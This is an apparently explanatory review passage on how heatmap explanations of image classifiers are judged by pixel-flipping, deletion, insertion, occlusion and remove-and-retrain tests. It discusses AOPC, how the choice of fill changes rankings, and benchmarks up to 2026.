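Sebastian Bach and his colleagues used a more systematic check than comparing maps by eye in their 2015 paper introducing layer-wise relevance propagation, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They flipped the pixels in images of handwritten digits in the order given by a heatmap and recorded how the prediction changed.

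They also flipped the pixels that a heatmap marked as evidence against a wrong class, such as the pixels in images of a 3 that counted against "8". The prediction for "3" fell sharply, and at some stages the classifier identified the digit as an 8. The change to an 8 is better evidence for the heatmap than the fall alone, because random damage to a 3 is unlikely to turn it into an 8. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well. The result looked like a noisy blob on a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

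Wojciech Samek and colleagues, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs. Their procedure is now usually called a deletion test, or pixel flipping:

1. Make a heatmap for the class that the network predicts.
2. Divide the photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their values on the heatmap.
3. Replace the top region with random values, run the network and record the score of the class.
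4. Leave that region as it is, replace the next one, and continue until 100 regions are gone.

Each region covers 0.157% of the photograph, so the test replaces 15.7% of it in total. Samek's group repeated it ten times to reduce the influence of the random values. If the heatmap ranks the regions well, the score should fall quickly. They measured this with the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with the sum running from k = 0 to L.

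Here xₖ is the photograph after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and f is the class score. The final figure is the average over all photographs, and higher is better.

For example, suppose two heatmaps select the same four regions of a photograph but rank them differently. The scores in the table are invented.

| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
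| Heatmap A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Heatmap B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

For heatmap A, the drops from the original score are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Their average is 0.50 (2.50 / 5). Both curves end at 0.10 because the same regions have been removed by then, but heatmap A ranked the most important one first.

### The 2015 ranking

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet and two scene collections, MIT Places and SUN397. They used a network trained on ImageNet for the ImageNet photographs and one trained on MIT Places for both sets of scenes. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with the deconvnet second and gradient maps last.

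On SUN397, gradient maps did worse than choosing regions at random. Samek's group suggest that the network's derivatives were less reliable for those photographs because it had not trained on SUN397. On MIT Places, the same network's gradient maps beat the random order, at least at first.

The deconvnet also clearly beat the random order, which gives some support to the 2013 pictures. But random order was the only control, and a simple edge map might have beaten it too. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that deconvnet pictures tend to follow the edges in a photograph whichever feature they start from. Many steps in a random order fall on plain sky or wall instead. The deconvnet's score therefore shows that it highlights regions that matter more than average, but not that it finds the ones specific to the class.

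Several of the people who ran this comparison, including Bach, had also developed the winning method, layer-wise relevance propagation. They argued that the test doesn't artificially favour their method, because it assumes only that a good heatmap ranks regions by their importance to the classifier. Their method is built on a different principle, that the pixels' shares must add up to the classifier's score. They also kept the settings from the original paper instead of tuning them, and used networks that other researchers had trained.

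This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they rigged the test, but a later proof makes the ranking less informative about backward rules. The comparison included two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, one of which did slightly better. Ancona and colleagues showed that this version is equivalent to the gradient multiplied by the pixel values if the network's only nonlinear units are rectifiers. The 2015 networks also normalized contrast, which the proof doesn't cover, so the equivalence is only approximate for them. Still, the winning map's main advantage may have been that it took the pixel values into account.

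That would make sense in a deletion test, because the effect of replacing a region depends on the region's original content as well as on the derivative. Samek's group acknowledge that gradient maps, which show the effect of small changes, are suited to a somewhat different question. So the result is a good reason not to treat a gradient map as showing what the network relies on, but it doesn't show that the derivatives are wrong.

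The comparison also offers a little evidence about objects and context. The heatmaps beat the random order by much more on ImageNet than on the scenes. Samek's group suggest that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, whereas the background matters less for recognizing objects. This agrees with Zeiler and Fergus, though evidence can be concentrated somewhere other than the object, as it was on the copyright tag in the horse photographs.

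### Comparing heatmaps with occlusion maps directly

A simpler check is to make an occlusion map of the same photograph and measure how closely it agrees with the heatmap. *Grad-CAM* did this for 2,510 photographs from Pascal 2007, using the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two maps rank all the positions in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Heatmap | Average rank correlation with the occlusion map |
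|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (contrastive excitation backprop) | 0.220 |
| Class activation map | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The Grad-CAM paper chose occlusion as the reference because it considered occlusion highly faithful to the network near the original image. It concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods.

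These correlations are surprisingly low, given that the same paper describes the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog as very similar. The correlations and the description could both be accurate, because most of a photograph has little effect on the output, and rank correlation gives the order of the unimportant parts as much weight as the order of the important ones. For example, if two 14 by 14 maps agreed perfectly on which 20 of the 196 cells matter most but otherwise ordered the cells independently, their rank correlation would be only about 0.27.

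But a correlation of 0.25 could also come from both maps having higher values near the centre, where the subject usually is. Any two such maps will agree to some extent. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the occlusion maps and a simple blob in the middle, so we can't tell how much of the 0.25 is due to this.

The differences between methods are probably not all due to chance. If the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.3 across photographs, its average over 2,510 photographs would have a standard error of about 0.006. The gap of 0.034 between Grad-CAM and c-MWP is well above that, while the gap of 0.007 between the two Grad-CAM variants isn't. So the experiment supports the claim that Grad-CAM agrees with one kind of occlusion map better than the other methods do. Calling it the most faithful method would also require assuming that occlusion maps are correct, and they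 can miss evidence that several regions share.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) introduced the versions of the test that later papers use most. Its deletion score, which Agarwal and Nguyen used to compare fills, is the area under the probability curve, so lower is better. For heatmap A in the example, the average of the five scores is 0.40, which is the original 0.90 minus the AOPC of 0.50. The deletion score and AOPC therefore rank heatmaps the same way if they use the same steps and fill.

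To compute the insertion score, the experimenter instead starts from an empty image, adds the most important pixels first, and measures how quickly the probability rises. A higher score is better. *RISE* argued that people can't judge whether a heatmap shows the true cause of a network's decision because they don't know that cause, and it proposed the two scores as automatic alternatives to human judgment.

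The paper also introduced a heatmap method of the same name. The method makes many copies of an image, hides a random set of soft-edged regions in each, and scores each pixel by the average prediction for the copies in which it was visible. It did best on the paper's own deletion test for a photograph of a goldfish.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion tests favour sharp maps, which concentrate on a few decisive places and so make the probability fall quickly. Insertion tests favour more spread-out maps. Computing the paper's own maps on finer grids improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. A researcher who reports only one score may therefore be measuring the map's sharpness as much as its faithfulness.

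*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with insertion when they measured how unusual the altered images were for a ResNet-50. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network had trained on, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion rankings changed less when they tried other fills, but they argue that this is misleading because a map can do well on insertion just by quickly making the image less unusual to the network.

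### When a steep fall is misleading

Even in a deletion test, the probability can fall sharply before the object is gone. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compared occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients by removing pixels from photographs and filling the gaps with a simple inpainting program. Integrated gradients averages the derivative as the image changes from the fill to the original. It gave by far the fastest fall at first, but then its curve levelled off.

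The review attributes the early fall to adversarial examples, images with small changes that mislead a network even though the object is still clearly visible. Occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation did not have this problem. Integrated gradients would have ranked first by AOPC over the first few steps, but only because of the adversarial effect. Plotting the whole curve and looking at some of the altered photographs are easy ways to catch this.

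*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran the test on several heatmaps, including deconvnet and gradient maps, and on random masks for comparison. The output fell both because the removed pixels carried information and because removing them left an unnatural pattern of isolated dots. Gradient and deconvnet maps are grainier than occlusion maps, so removing their top pixels one by one can make the second effect larger. Samek's group avoided much of this effect by replacing whole 9 by 9 regions.

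A program that searches for high scores can exploit such weaknesses. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimized maps directly for their effect on the output and then applied them to a black image. ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 97.1% of cases, and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, in 99.5%. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the predictions must have come from the maps' own patterns. A rule that limits the activations inside the network reduced the rate for ResNet-50 to 0.1%. Fong and Vedaldi's early learned masks had a similar problem.

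### How the fill changes the ranking

The deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with something, so it shares the main weakness of the 2013 experiment. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters. They combined five ways of filling the removed pixels, four region counts and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 variants of the test. They used each variant to rank the same heatmap methods on 100 ImageNet photographs.

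Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. In the second test, a good map should keep the probability high for as long as possible. The paper warns that someone who wants to promote a particular method could choose the variant where it does best.

In the table, the ranking of three methods depends on whether the fill came from other training photographs or from a diffusion model, which generates content to match the rest of the image.

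| Fill | Removed first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | Most important | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Gradient map |
| Training photographs | Least important | Relevance propagation | Gradient map | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | Relevance propagation | Gradient map | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Gradient map |

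To find out why, Blücher and colleagues hid random regions and recorded R, the average probability of the original class. If R is low, the fill ruins the prediction almost regardless of which regions it covers. The choice of fill affected R far more than the number or shape of the regions did. Training also mattered, as a ResNet-50 trained with a more elaborate modern procedure stayed confident in the correct class when plain patches covered much of the photograph, but the standard version did not.

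R also limits how far a heatmap's ordering can beat the random order. If R is 0.1, removing the most important regions first can beat it by at most 0.1, because the average probability can't go below zero, while removing the least important first can beat it by up to 0.9. When R was low, the random order beat established methods. A low R could also explain why gradient maps did poorly on SUN397, since the 2015 test filled many small regions with random values, but nobody has reported R for that experiment.

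They solve this by running the test in both directions and subtracting one average probability from the other, as Pihlgren and Främling later did. The maximum gain is then R + (1 − R) = 1, whatever the fill. This reduced the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and those 7 differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

Picard and colleagues dispute that this solves the problem. They tested more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a wider range of fills, and the rankings depended on the fill even with the combined score. Their deletion rankings were unstable for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

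They also proved that the instability can occur even in a linear model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 0.9. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 0.9, so x₂ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each input instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ matters more. With a zero fill, the best possible maps for a linear model are occlusion, *RISE*, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. With added noise, the best are gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

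Both rankings in this example are valid, because the zero fill measures the effect of removing an input while the other fill measures the effect of disturbing it. Removal is the relevant test of whether a network needs the object, so a poor score for gradient maps with a zero fill is meaningful, but it does not show that gradient maps are bad in general.

A good fill should remove the information and still leave an image the network can handle normally. None of the existing fills that Picard's group tried, including inpainting, did both. With most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the fill covered the entire image. The group proposes computing a fill image for each network that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer close to zero, and reports a better balance between the two aims.

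### Judging occlusion maps by occlusion

Deletion tests can also favor occlusion maps over other heatmaps. The first step of a deletion test hides the region that a map ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. An occlusion map is made by hiding each region in turn and measuring the same drop, so its top region is the one with the largest drop. If the test and the occlusion map use the same regions and the same fill, no other map can do better on that step.

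The later steps are less circular, because they hide several regions together, while the occlusion map was made by hiding each one alone. With the two identical dogs, the map gives no reason to hide either dog early, so it would do badly. But if the regions contribute independently, as in a linear model, the occlusion map is guaranteed to score best at every step. The same concern applies to some degree to LIME, RISE and the other methods in the framework of Covert and colleagues.

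Blücher and colleagues measured how much better a map of Shapley values scores when the same fill is used to compute the map and to test it. The table gives scores for 25 regions per photograph, with an inpainting program filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. Higher scores are better, and a random map scores zero.

| Map | Score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 |
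| Shapley values, average colour as fill | 0.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 |
| One region hidden at a time, same fill as the test | 0.33 |
| Gradient map | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.05 |

Matching the fill improved scores by up to 0.07, but the Shapley maps ranked first even without it. Their advantage therefore does not come only from the shared fill, although they still share the general approach of hiding regions.

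Blücher's group conclude that occlusion-based maps are significantly more faithful than those made by backward passes, but this is too broad for their own results. Hiding one region at a time, the method most like the 2013 test, scored slightly below layer-wise relevance propagation, even though the former had the matching fill and the latter needs only one backward pass. The higher scores came from hiding many combinations of regions.

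Because occlusion maps and deletion tests share an approach, they also share its errors. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give an example from aerial photographs. A network gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.90, and covering part of the farmland with a black patch raised this to 0.99. An occlusion map and a deletion test that both used a black fill would count that farmland as evidence against the class, so exposing the error would require a second fill.

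None of this seriously undermines the test's original purpose. Gradient and deconvnet maps are computed without hiding any part of the image, so if they highlight the regions that matter when hidden, the agreement can't come from sharing a procedure with the test. Deletion is therefore more convincing as a check on these maps than as a way to compare them with occlusion maps.

### Retraining after removal

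*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing networks on unfamiliar images. The experimenter removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest in every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy is unlikely to be caused by unfamiliar fill. Hooker's group trained five networks for each heatmap method and each amount of removal to average out differences between training runs.

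If accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get elsewhere. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues note that when a group of inputs is completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. With guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. With Grad-CAM, it fell much sooner. The first two methods may look worse on this test partly because their maps pick out scattered pixels. The neighbours of a missing pixel often have nearly the same colour, so a retrained network can learn to use them instead.

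The paper found some support for this explanation, as smoothing its own maps made them score about as well as Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a newer method, ROAD. Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced ROAD in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, where they point out that existing tests produce conflicting rankings and can require a great deal of computation. They also discuss how the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as a silhouette does.

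ROAR has a more basic limitation for understanding a particular network. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR measures a series of retrained networks, so its results reflect which features in the dataset are informative more than which ones the original network used. Suppose a network recognizes boats only by the water. Removing the water from every image and retraining would probably produce a network that recognizes hulls, and accuracy might hardly fall. ROAR would then give a poor score to a heatmap that correctly highlighted the water. An ordinary deletion test keeps the original network, so it is more relevant to the question Zeiler and Fergus asked, even though it uses images unlike those the network was trained on.

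*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* connects these tests to mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations. It describes heatmap methods as building blocks for that research and argues that researchers need sound benchmarks to tell which methods reveal how a network works.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Researchers still use deletion tests widely, including on vision transformers. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches of each ImageNet photograph one by one, setting them to zero, and ran the test in both directions. Its own method, BiCAM, had the best combined score at 0.382, ahead of AGCAM at 0.369 and layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.340. But AGCAM did slightly better on removing the most important patches alone, lowering the average probability to 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165, so BiCAM's lead depends on the scoring method. The paper also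 filled removed patches with zeros, even though a vision transformer can leave patches out entirely.

Nishankar and colleagues found that a popular faithfulness score did not distinguish between the heatmap methods in their benchmark. To compute the score, they hid random sets of pixels and checked whether the output fell more when the heatmap gave those pixels higher values. All the average scores, including those for occlusion, were between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences were consistent with chance (p = 0.57).

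This reflects the score more than the maps. Each set had 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the photograph, and so few pixels scattered over the image would rarely hide any part of the object. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map first, so a region that lowered the probability of the class counted the same as one that raised it. That discards information that occlusion maps contain and the usual gradient maps don't. Nishankar's group say that other settings might give different results.

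A second faithfulness score, calculated by hiding pixels step by step, varied more. Occlusion scored 0.160 on ResNet-50 and 0.234 on one efficient transformer, but −0.045 on Swin, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on another transformer. The differences between methods just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

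Occlusion's slowness also makes it hard to use as a routine check. In the same benchmark, an occlusion map took 11 seconds per image on average and a Grad-CAM map took 0.03 seconds. Occlusion is fast enough for checking a few hundred photographs, but not for explaining every prediction of a system in use.

Occlusion has done better in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested three convnets on two collections of photographs. They hid the top-ranked 20% of pixels inside an object and measured how far the network's confidence in that object fell. Confidence fell most when the ranking came from maps made by masking squares of a grid, but gradient-based maps were faster to compute and more stable under small changes such as noise or brightness. On insertion,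 a gradient-based method that produces broad maps scored highest.

The circularity objection applies here too, because masking was used both to produce the best maps and to rank them. But Sakib's group also hid the top-ranked pixels outside the object and recorded how much the network's confidence in the object dropped, which most deletion tests don't measure. Reporting this drop separately from the one caused by hiding object pixels makes a deletion test informative about context, because a single curve doesn't show whether the removed pixels belonged to the object or its surroundings.

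*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applied the same insertion and deletion scores to Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images in words, on six benchmarks. The model wrote out its reasoning and answer once, and that text was kept fixed while parts of the input were removed in order of importance. If the importance map is good, the model's support for that text should drop quickly. One version of the test removes only parts of the image, making it a fairly direct extension of the grey-square occlusion test.
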